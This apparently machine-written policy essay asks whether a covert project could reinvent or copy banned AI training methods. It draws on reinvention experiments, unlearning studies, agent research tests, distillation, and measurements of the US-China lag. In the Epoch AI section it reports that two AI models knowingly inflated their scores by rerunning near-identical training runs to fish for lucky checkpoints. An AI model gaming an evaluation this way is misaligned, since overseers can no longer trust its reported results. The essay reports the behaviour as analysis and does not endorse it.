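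But larger legal runs would make such methods easier to find. Forethought points out that at today's scale even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin, so nobody could overlook it for long. If so, a ban on methods works less well as computing power grows, as it would under Plan A. The covert project's best chance at a compute-dependent method may then be to wait until a legal company comes across it.

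### Data and post-training

The three studies provide little information about two sources of recent progress, one of which is data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a typical published model design and a typical public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained different combinations with up to 10^19 operations. Better text improved efficiency by a factor of 12, compared with only 3.7 for better designs.

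A covert project could easily run experiments of that size, so it could probably repeat much of this work on filtering text. It is less clear whether the gains would last. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well, and that many design changes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

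The other source is post-training, in which developers improve a pretrained model, for example by rewarding it for correct answers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved as much on some tests as they would have with ten times the pretraining computation. No public study has measured how that gain changes with scale.

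There are reasons to expect the computing power needed to discover new methods to grow. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, needs a model that sometimes succeeds. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that it began to work on language models partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward by default. Forethought adds that small models stop improving under such training much earlier than large ones, but calls the evidence only suggestive.

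If this is right, somebody working with models the size of GPT-2 would have dismissed reasoning training as useless. A covert project today could avoid that mistake by starting from a strong open model that somebody else has pretrained. Post-training methods may therefore take less computing power to reinvent than equally valuable pretraining methods, even if they depend just as much on scale.

### A method that needs few chips

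All of this evidence comes from language models. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one the human brain uses. Byrnes argues that such an algorithm must exist, since people have one, and must be fairly simple, since the instructions for building a brain fit in the human genome. Researchers are looking for it with toy models and publishing what they find.

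On this view, training a human-level system from scratch would take about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, or roughly 2 × 10^22 operations. One gaming chip might do it in many months, and ten H100s in a few weeks. Such a run would fall below MIRI's limits on both chips and operations. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years, and that tens of thousands of groups could then build it. He thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate research on toy models that the idea is not worth discussing.

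The most detailed reply is a comment by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt expects the first versions of any new algorithm to be weak, inefficient, and useful only on very large clusters. On this view, somebody with a much bigger cluster would have used the same approach to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Greenblatt also thinks a simple core idea does not mean quick progress. A 30-page guide could explain how modern language models work, but developing them took many years.

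If Greenblatt is right, small private groups are less of a worry, because they would not be the first to make the algorithm work. His view is less reassuring about states. Half a million H100s is a very large cluster, and if companies obeyed a ban on the new approach, they would not produce the early versions that might alert everyone else.

Other commenters doubt that the algorithm is within reach. One noted that several rivals to the transformer match it without clearly beating it, which suggests the gains come from scale. Another replied that the rivals may share a limit because they all take the same general approach. A third pointed out that neuroscientists have searched for the brain's learning algorithm for a long time without finding it.

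Cheaper computing weakens that last objection. According to one comment, the brain performs very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations in a human lifetime, and a training run of that size cost about $200,000 in 2025 and will probably cost around $30,000 within five years. Researchers could not afford many experiments at that scale until recently, so past failures are weak evidence. The commenter still didn't think this argument alone justified more than about a 25% chance of human-level AI within ten years.

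Another of Byrnes's answers to the objection that somebody would already have found such an algorithm is that it may be hard to find. The essay's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem still unsolved when Byrnes wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. Many proofs that took great effort to find look simple afterwards, and the same could be true of the algorithm.

Byrnes and the participant who gave the 90% figure draw opposite conclusions from the same history. If almost all progress since 2018 came from scaling up one good idea, small laboratories seem to have contributed little that matters. Byrnes infers that once people find the right idea, they quickly get most of the gains from it, so the next such idea would also develop quickly, and with fewer chips, but does not consider the analogy strong evidence either way. A shortage of chips would limit what a covert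 project could do with the next idea if it is like the transformer, but if it is like the algorithm Byrnes expects, only keeping people from finding it would help.

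## Experiments in which people or AI systems tried to reinvent a method

Records of the computing power used to find past methods show how much computing a search takes, but not how often searches succeed. One way to find out is to ask people to reinvent an existing method without seeing it. In 1964, Livermore, a US nuclear weapons design laboratory, did this with the atomic bomb.

The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified records, has collected what little the US government has released about this Nth Country Experiment. The name came from American officials' worry about which country, the "Nth", would get the bomb next. Livermore chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had never designed weapons, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use published sources and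 the laboratory's computers but no secret information. A committee followed their work and communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

Livermore expected the work to take a year. It took nearly three, ending in December 1966, though the physicists worked part-time and put in only about three person-years in total. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at Livermore, told them that a bomb of their design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about as large as the one at Hiroshima.

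Three years may overstate the difficulty. The team chose the harder of two approaches, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and said they could have finished the other much sooner. Two reviewers pointed out that a government in a hurry might choose the easier one. But Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. These three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

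Unlike the scientists who built the first bomb, they also knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published work in neighboring fields. A covert project would start with similar advantages if governments banned an AI method after someone had shown that it worked. The experiment therefore tested whether people could reinvent a method when they had a strong hint. The team also noticed what they called possible security leaks, at the laboratory and in print, so even this carefully isolated group may have had some help.

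The experiment stopped at a design on paper. One estimate in the report put the plant for making the nuclear material at $60 million, with several hundred staff and running costs of about $10 million a year. A covert AI project that knows a method would likewise still need chips to use it. The physicists thought their design was credible without a test but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. Most new AI training methods are also hard to judge on paper, and researchers find out whether they work by running them.

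### Making models forget classic algorithms

The Nth Country Experiment would be hard to repeat with AI researchers because they already know the important methods. A language model, however, can be made to forget a method, at least partly. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to remove 20 classic computer science algorithms from small models, one at a time, and then gave each model problems that call for that algorithm.

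Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, finds the shortest route from one point in a network, such as a road map, to every other point. It repeatedly takes the nearest point it has not yet processed, fixes the distance to it, and checks whether going through that point shortens the route to its neighbors. To remove the algorithm from a model, the researchers asked the model many questions about it and rewarded readable answers that revealed nothing about how it works. They mixed in ordinary math and coding questions to preserve the model's other skills.

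They then asked the model for a program that finds shortest routes, with a time limit too short for slow methods. The model could run code and submit a solution, and if the solution failed, another copy of the model commented on the failure. The model made 128 attempts with no hint, 128 with a general hint about the approach, and 128 with a step-by-step description in words.

Each table entry gives the share of attempts that solved the Dijkstra problems, followed by how many of the 20 algorithms the model recovered at least once.

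| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 56%, 10 algorithms | 70%, 13 algorithms | 86%, 20 algorithms |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 9%, 6 algorithms | 36%, 9 algorithms | 50%, 16 algorithms |
| Gemma-4-12B | 88%, 11 algorithms | 95%, 14 algorithms | 100%, 20 algorithms |

Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any model. Difficulty explains much of this. Of the 12 algorithms that a Chinese programming site rates as fairly easy, 11 were recovered by at least one model, but none of the 6 that it rates as harder were.

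Some of the successes at reinventing Dijkstra's algorithm probably came from memory. All three models forgot it less thoroughly than any of the other 19 algorithms, and their answers still revealed some knowledge of it on between 18% and 28% of test questions.

The results give a rough idea of k, the boost from a hint in the simple model of reinvention. Averaged over all 20 algorithms, a general hint multiplied the success rate by 1.2 to 2, depending on the model tested, and a step-by-step hint multiplied it by 2 to 7. The earlier calculations assumed that k was 5.

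However, a single multiplier describes the results poorly. A general hint was enough for at least one model to recover five of the nine algorithms that no model found alone, though usually in a small share of attempts. The other four needed the step-by-step description, which is so close to the full method that a regulator would call it a leak. One of the four was Strassen's algorithm, a fast way of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), on which Gemma's success rate rose from zero with a general hint to 88% with step-by-step instructions. The wording of a ban would probably be closer to a general hint, which may not help much with hard methods.

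More feedback did not help the first Qwen model recover more algorithms either. Its average success rate was 30% with comments on failed attempts, 21% without them, and 37% with comments from a stronger model, but it recovered 10 algorithms in all three cases.

Zhao and colleagues treat their success rates as a rough upper limit on what the models could have invented, because a model that had never been trained on an algorithm should do worse than one that retains traces of it. In another test that supports this view, they left four models intact, including two with around 30 billion parameters, but stopped them from writing the algorithm's name. Success rates fell by 23 percentage points on average, so the models had been relying partly on the name to recall the rest of the algorithm.

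Removing an algorithm sometimes damaged a model's other skills. Gemma's score on a standard math competition fell from 82% to 46% after the researchers removed an algorithm used in text compression, and to 53% after they removed one for matching workers to jobs. Both are among the nine algorithms that no model recovered, and the damage may have caused some of those failures. The nine failures are therefore doubtful evidence of a limit, even for the models in the study, which had 4 to 12 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best systems.

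### Asking stronger models for a new training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested two much stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on a task closer to what a covert project would want. Each model had to invent a method for the later stages of training. Human researchers had already published a good one, called SDPO, but only after the two models had finished training.

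In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model receives a single score for each attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces SDPO, a method that also uses text explaining a failure, such as an error message, and needs no stronger model as a teacher. Sol and Fable 5 had to beat an existing baseline with 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared their gains with SDPO's.

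On a generous reading, Sol's best method gave 35% of SDPO's gain. It also slowed training, and with equal training time its share fell to 15%. The improvement seems to have come from older methods that were already part of Sol's knowledge. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, and Epoch AI put its share of SDPO's gain at 2%.

Both models also inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs so that one would score well by chance, and their reasoning shows that they were aware of this. Fable 5's notes describe the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A covert project that relied on agents like these would have to repeat their experiments before trusting the results.

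Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished the write-up, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO that it seems to have remembered. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO, got several bad results and gave up. Neither model matched the original method, and Fable 5 didn't match it either when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

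This is quite different from the unlearning study, where a step-by-step description was usually enough. Dijkstra's algorithm fits in a few lines, and a program for it either passes the test or doesn't. A training method depends on many settings that a paper may not explain, and a poor result can mean the idea is bad, the code has a mistake or the run was unlucky. A leaked description may therefore help a project less than the word "leak" suggests, at least until the agents get better at carrying methods out.

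### Research without a score

Agents do worse when nobody gives them a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the main questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personalities that language models adopt and one on models for tables of data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for chips to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

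The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, renting chips and fixing machines that crashed. They also had good ideas at the start, and both graders noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own. But the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on poor data. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after 5. Both left more than half of their model-use budget unspent, and when AI reviewers criticized a draft, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

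Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. Two of the lead researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, publicly doubt that AI progress will be explosive, and they acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that this view could have influenced the work. They recruited collaborators with other views, and in a repeat of one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

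For a covert project, the most important part of this result may be how easily the agents came up with ideas. If agents quickly arrive at the same first hypotheses as experts, keeping an idea secret gives little protection. The agents lacked the judgment to stay with a promising idea after a bad first test, but a covert project could get that judgment from a few experienced people.

### New algorithms from AI systems in 2026

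In the same autumn as Epoch AI's test, OpenAI released AI-generated algorithms for two long-standing problems. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes the first, a faster way to multiply matrices. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n^3 steps. Strassen reduced the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and later researchers brought it down to about 2.37. Maier reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 2.25, a result that outside researchers have since proved independently. In November, the company published a proof that no method can do better, and formalized the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

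Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), reports another AI solution from OpenAI, this time in linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under a set of limits. The number of steps in the new algorithm depends on how many variables and limits a problem has, not on how long its numbers are. OpenAI released it in November, and Huiberts calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimization.

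The small models in the unlearning study never found Strassen's algorithm without step-by-step instructions, while OpenAI's system found a method with a much lower exponent than Strassen's. The study's upper limit therefore applies only to the models it tested. The study is still useful for comparing levels of hint, but not for estimating what a well-equipped project could reinvent.

The new algorithms will not necessarily make AI training cheaper. An exponent describes how running time grows as matrices become very large, and a method with a better exponent can still be slower at the sizes people use. But the algorithms do show that AI systems can find methods nobody could have taught them.

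One likely reason similar systems failed to match SDPO is that their work was harder to check than a mathematical result. In mathematics, a model can try thousands of arguments, discard the ones that fail and be sure about the one that is left. The two papers in what Kirgis and colleagues call the shadow experiment had no such test. Training methods fall somewhere in between, because they can be scored, but the score is noisy and each measurement takes chip time.

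This matters for a ban because a covert project can measure its progress on much of what it wants, such as reducing the computation needed for a given level of performance. AI as Normal Technology notes that progress in making existing AI systems faster and cheaper has been rapid because it is measurable. AI agents have already outdone human experts at speeding up the training of models the size of GPT-2, according to work that Kirgis and colleagues cite. A project with few chips can run experiments of that size, although a method that works best in a small model may not work best in a larger one.

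### Proving that a rediscovery was independent

All of these experiments depend on the searcher not already having the answer. If some of the answer has reached the searcher anyway, usually through a model's training data, researchers call this contamination. To avoid it, Livermore isolated people, Zhao and colleagues removed knowledge from models, and Epoch AI used a paper too recent for its models to have read. That last approach doesn't work for long, as Epoch AI found when newer models arrived.

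A dispute in biology shows how hard it can be to settle the matter afterwards. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic announced on September 23, 2026, that its Claude models had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system looks somewhat like CRISPR, the bacterial machinery that scientists adapted for editing genes. About 950 AI agents searched genetic databases for 21 hours, and Anthropic said its scientists gave them only high-level direction.

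Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work from Mestre's group. The group had studied the system for four years and used Claude regularly for three of them. Mestre had put draft chapters and analyses into a private Claude account. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replies that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists could not read them. There is no public evidence that Anthropic used the group's work.

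Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of copying. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre suggests that either some of the work reached the model in training or, more likely, people guided the search more than the announcement implied. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists. Experts who choose where agents look and which of their reports to follow up can pass on a lot of knowledge without writing it down. Anthropic did not publish the exact prompts, so outsiders can't judge how much guidance they contained.

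A third explanation is that two groups found the same thing independently, as many of Ogburn and Thomas's inventors did. Earlier researchers had already identified the enzyme at the center of the system, and the databases were available to search. No public evidence confirms this explanation or rules it out.

Inspectors who discovered a covert project using a forbidden method would also be unsure whether the method had leaked or been reinvented. If it had leaked from a legal laboratory, better security there might protect the next method. If the project had reinvented it, better security would not help, and regulators would have learned that other projects could do the same.

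A secret project would not need to reinvent the method independently, so the contamination that ruins an experiment would help it. GPT-6 Astra's partial copy of SDPO suggests that a trained model can preserve a method much as a researcher's memory does. If companies had released such a model before a ban, everyone who had downloaded it would still have whatever it had learned, even if the original papers disappeared. Governments could require developers to remove a banned method from later models, but the unlearning study suggests that some knowledge would remain.

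### A covert project with AI researchers

Epoch AI's budget of 3,000 chip-hours was tiny by the standards of a state. If those chips were about as fast as H100s, a state project with 500,000 H100e could make 4,000 attempts of that size a day, while a private group with 16 chips would need about eight days for one. A failure rate that looks hopeless in a laboratory test might therefore be acceptable to a state. If one attempt in a thousand produced a method as good as SDPO, the state project would average four successes a day, and the private group would wait an average of more than twenty years for its first.

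Those numbers assume that the attempts are independent, and they may not be. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. In the unlearning study, some algorithms had no successes in 128 attempts with any of the three models, and we don't know whether 100,000 attempts would have helped. The project would also have to recognize the good result among thousands of bad ones, using agents that exaggerate. For a method that cuts training costs, it could do so by rerunning the best candidates.

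Agents could also make up for a shortage of staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the people on their team. Taken literally, this means that six people with agents are worth ten without, or 1.7 times as much research effort per person. In the simple model, with a = 0.5, this would shorten an average wait of 10 years to a little under 8. The effect is modest, and it applies only if the project also gets 1.7 times as much out of its chips, but the underlying figures are changing fast.

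Agents can already carry out known methods with little supervision. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled the later stages of training for a smaller OpenAI model from fairly vague instructions. A secret project with a few experienced researchers and many agents would therefore combine human judgment with the engineering labor that small groups usually lack. The experiments by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues left agents to work alone, and the Nth Country physicists had no agents, so none of these experiments measured what people and agents could do together.

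Successes in such tests are also stronger evidence than failures. Three young physicists designed a working bomb, which shows that a government could do the same. The failure of two models to invent SDPO shows only that those models failed with that budget, and the next generation may succeed. Evidence that reinvention is hard will usually come from tests of older systems than the ones a project is using.

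Regulators could still run experiments like these before banning a method that only a few people know. They could give the strongest available agents, working with a small team of experts, the problem the method solves and see how long they take. They could repeat the test with a second team that also sees the text of the proposed ban. If the second team finished much sooner, the regulators would know their wording revealed too much. If the first team finished within weeks, a ban on the method would delay a covert project very little.

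## How quickly published and demonstrated methods spread

Reinvention experiments are small and rare, but AI companies often copy one another, and many of the dates when they did so are public. A company can copy a rival without hiring its staff or stealing its files. It can read the rival's published papers and code, use a working product as a hint when looking for the method behind it, or train its own model on the product's answers, which is called distillation.

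### GPT-3 and o1

OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in a paper in May 2020. The paper gave the design, the mix of training text and the size of the training run, but OpenAI did not release the model. Other developers took between seven months and two years to match it. DeepMind trained a larger model, Gopher, in November and December 2020. A team led by Huawei announced a Chinese model of similar size in April 2021. Meta released OPT-175B, a close copy that outside researchers could get for free, in May 2022.

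All three teams could read the same paper, so their delays mostly had other causes. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), a set of case studies of GPT-3 and similar models, points to the cost of computing and the shortage of engineers who could manage training at that scale. Meta's team had to restart its two-month run by hand at least 35 times because hardware failed. Cottier also says that a steady supply of published datasets, smaller models and software tools sped up the followers.

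DeepMind was about seven months behind OpenAI with Gopher, but because it didn't announce the model until December 2021, the gap between announcements was a year and a half. A covert project would announce nothing, so outsiders would probably overestimate its lag too.

OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, is a better test of how much a hint helps because OpenAI did not publish the method. When OpenAI released a preview in September 2024, it said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering. It also published charts showing that scores rose with more of this training and more time to think. It published a few samples of the model's reasoning but hid the rest from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, or that a second model graded each step.

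Ten weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model. In January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1 as a downloadable model, along with a paper. The training method was simpler than many had guessed. DeepSeek gave a base model problems with checkable answers, collected several attempts at each, and rewarded the attempts that did better than the group's average, without grading the intermediate steps. One version, trained this way without any worked examples, went from 15.6% to 71% on a hard American math contest. DeepSeek also tried grading the steps and using tree search, but reported that neither worked for it.

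DeepSeek could learn from o1 that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked, and roughly how well, but it had to work out the reward and the training procedure itself. That took four months, with a head start: DeepSeek had published the group-scoring technique in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, and it finished a strong new base model in December. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published a similar method in the same week as R1. Both teams were already close to the answer, so their speed is weak evidence of how long a team starting further back would take.

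Within days of the method's publication, a team at Berkeley reported the same effect in a small model that solves number puzzles, using under $30 of computing. Such a model is far less capable than a useful reasoning model.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes an earlier case in which a hint helped others catch up. Within seven months of the release of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it despite limited public information. The essay compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory succeeds, the others realize they can do it too and try much harder.

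AI systems can now do some of this reconstruction. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, read security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model used these fixes to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A fix is a strong hint about the flaw it repairs, and a working attack is easy to recognize.

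Mathematical results spread even more easily. Outsiders re-proved OpenAI's faster method for multiplying matrices within weeks of its publication. They knew that an exponent of 2.25 was achievable, had a proof to read, and could check their own without a training run. A training method spreads more slowly because people copying it also have to find chips and get the details right.

### Six months or eight?

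The debate over bans includes two rough estimates of the American lead over China. Scher and colleagues expect a pause by the United States alone to gain six months. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan puts the lead at perhaps eight months and is unsure whether it will grow or shrink. Current measurements support both figures, but the measured lead depends heavily on which tests the evaluator uses.

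Epoch AI combines many public tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has used it to compare closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months. This rule is generous to open models, because one counts as level if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the gap is six months.

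A third calculation gives a lag of just under seven months. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), borrows its method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

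p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. By this method, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked only about two months behind. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included two whose questions are not public, which would make them hard for a developer to train for.

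In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on 70 hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. The table gives the main results alongside those of the other two groups.

| Comparison | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months |
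| Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Chinese and US models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and US models, June 2026 | CAISI | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| Open and closed models on hacking, mid-2026 | UK AISI | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
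| Open and closed models on hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

Public rankings can make the gap between Chinese and American models look much smaller. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one ranking of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On Moonshot's own list of 35 tests, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found a larger gap in cyber capabilities. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, the American models gained full control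 of the target in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

Private tests also suggest that open models took longer to catch up with o1 than the four months between o1 and R1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that, on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, open models still hadn't matched o1 eleven months after its preview. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may slightly exaggerate the gap, because some companies that host open models run them badly.

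DeepSeek had therefore found a method that worked, but not everything that made o1 good. The four months the idea took to spread is the more relevant number for a ban on methods, while the longer lag matters more for a ban meant to keep a certain level of capability out of reach.

All these measurements show how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. The follower may need more or less time than that to reach the leader's current level. UK AISI warns that the narrower gap it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

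### What distillation transfers

A company that can query a rival's model can copy some of its abilities without learning how the rival built it. This is called distillation, and it takes little data. About four billion tokens (pieces of text, mostly shorter than a word) are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, according to Epoch AI, which thinks the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for stopping the practice, describes Chinese laboratories creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) replies that distillation is a widely accepted industry technique.

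How much a student model gains from distillation depends on its size. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. On a set of math problems, the smaller model scored 83.9%, against R1's 97.3%. Narrow skills such as solving math problems therefore transfer well even to small models, while broad knowledge mostly does not. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its broad set of abilities.

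Distillation also doesn't replace reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, citing the researcher Nathan Lambert, expects followers to need their own training environments and large training runs for reinforcement learning. The teacher's answers also don't reveal its design, data or training procedure, so a follower who relies on them is less able to make the next improvement. The teacher's owner can also limit copying by hiding the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, or by not releasing its best models.

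Estimates of how much distillation has helped Chinese companies vary. Heffernan reports a high estimate from the Institute for Progress, that distillation closes about half of a 13-month lead. This estimate seems to start from the gap in chips and attribute the difference to distillation, though some of it could come from smuggled chips or good engineering. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that copying American models accounts for at most a relatively small part of that model's strength. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and points to the real innovations that Chinese laboratories have published. Epoch AI takes a middle position, guessing that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power several times over but does not close it.

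Distillation mainly lets a covert project catch up with the best model it can query. Under Plan A, that would be a model offered by a legal company, below the ceiling both governments had agreed to. A project trying to exceed the ceiling would have no stronger model to distill. If no legal company used a banned method, nobody could distill that method's results.

### Less publishing since 2023

Leading American companies now reveal much less about their methods. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The same year, the Washington Post reported that Google would share papers only after turning the work into products. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Chinese companies take about that long to catch up,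 so they may have matched the models that use a paper's ideas by the time it appears.

Chinese companies have partly filled the gap by publishing models and detailed reports, which their rivals can also read. This may not last. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models proprietary, and Epoch AI sees recent signs of this at Alibaba.

There is little sign that the secrecy has lengthened the lag. Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap between open and closed models grew from three months to four, a small change given the uncertainty in both figures. UK AISI found that the gap had narrowed on hacking tasks. Tang Jie, the chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has said the gap between the US and China may be widening. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that this gap could reach nine months,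 and blames export controls and a crackdown on distillation rather than unpublished research.

None of these measurements can separate the effect of publishing less from everything else that changed. Distillation, smuggled chips and new Chinese research may have made up for the papers that American companies held back. The products may also have mattered more than the papers. OpenAI kept its method secret in 2024, and the followers needed only to know that reasoning training worked. The companies also had to sell the results, which limited their secrecy in a way that need not apply to a ban.

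### What a covert project would lack

Others followed quickly, which shows how little protection a method has once a company has demonstrated it. If governments had banned reasoning training the day after OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek's researchers would still have had the hint from that release and the group-scoring technique. A ban before any demonstration would have left them with only the technique.

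A small staff might not be much of an obstacle for a secret project. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025. A shortage of chips would be a bigger obstacle. Chinese companies together have roughly a sixteenth of American computing power, whereas the covert project in the AI Futures Project's scenario would have a 400th of the world's. Even a project that knew which methods work would still need computing power for experiments. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, even though they can study everything that American companies release.

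The followers also had advantages that a strict ban would take away. They read a large current research literature, used public software, queried their rivals' models, and attracted investors and customers by showing what they had built. Anthropic thinks that closing just two of these routes, distillation and illicit access to chips, could extend the American lead to between 12 and 24 months. Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends, and its estimate assumes the research literature stays open. A ban that also closed the literature would presumably extend the lead further, though nobody has measured by how much.

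The cases also leave out failures, because companies that tried to reproduce o1 and gave up had little reason to say so publicly. The famous replications are therefore the fast ones, and their developers had a leader to follow. Scher and colleagues' six months is a reasonable estimate of how long a follower would take to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Going further would probably be slower, because there would be no new products to learn from.

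A private group depends even more on what others release. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less before. Companies with large clusters trained those small models and gave them away. According to its critic, Plan A would ban further advanced open-weight models, which would leave a private group with the ones it had already downloaded.

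## How methods spread through people and leaks

If a ban stopped everyone from publishing a forbidden method or selling products that used it, a covert project could no longer follow a leader the way DeepSeek followed OpenAI. Its best remaining source would be the people who already knew the method.

A trained model is one very large file that its owner can keep on a few guarded servers, but a method is spread across code on many laptops, documents, chat messages, and the memories of everyone who has worked with it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organization RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for such methods, including practical know-how as well as formal techniques. Some are too big to memorize, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit in a few sentences.

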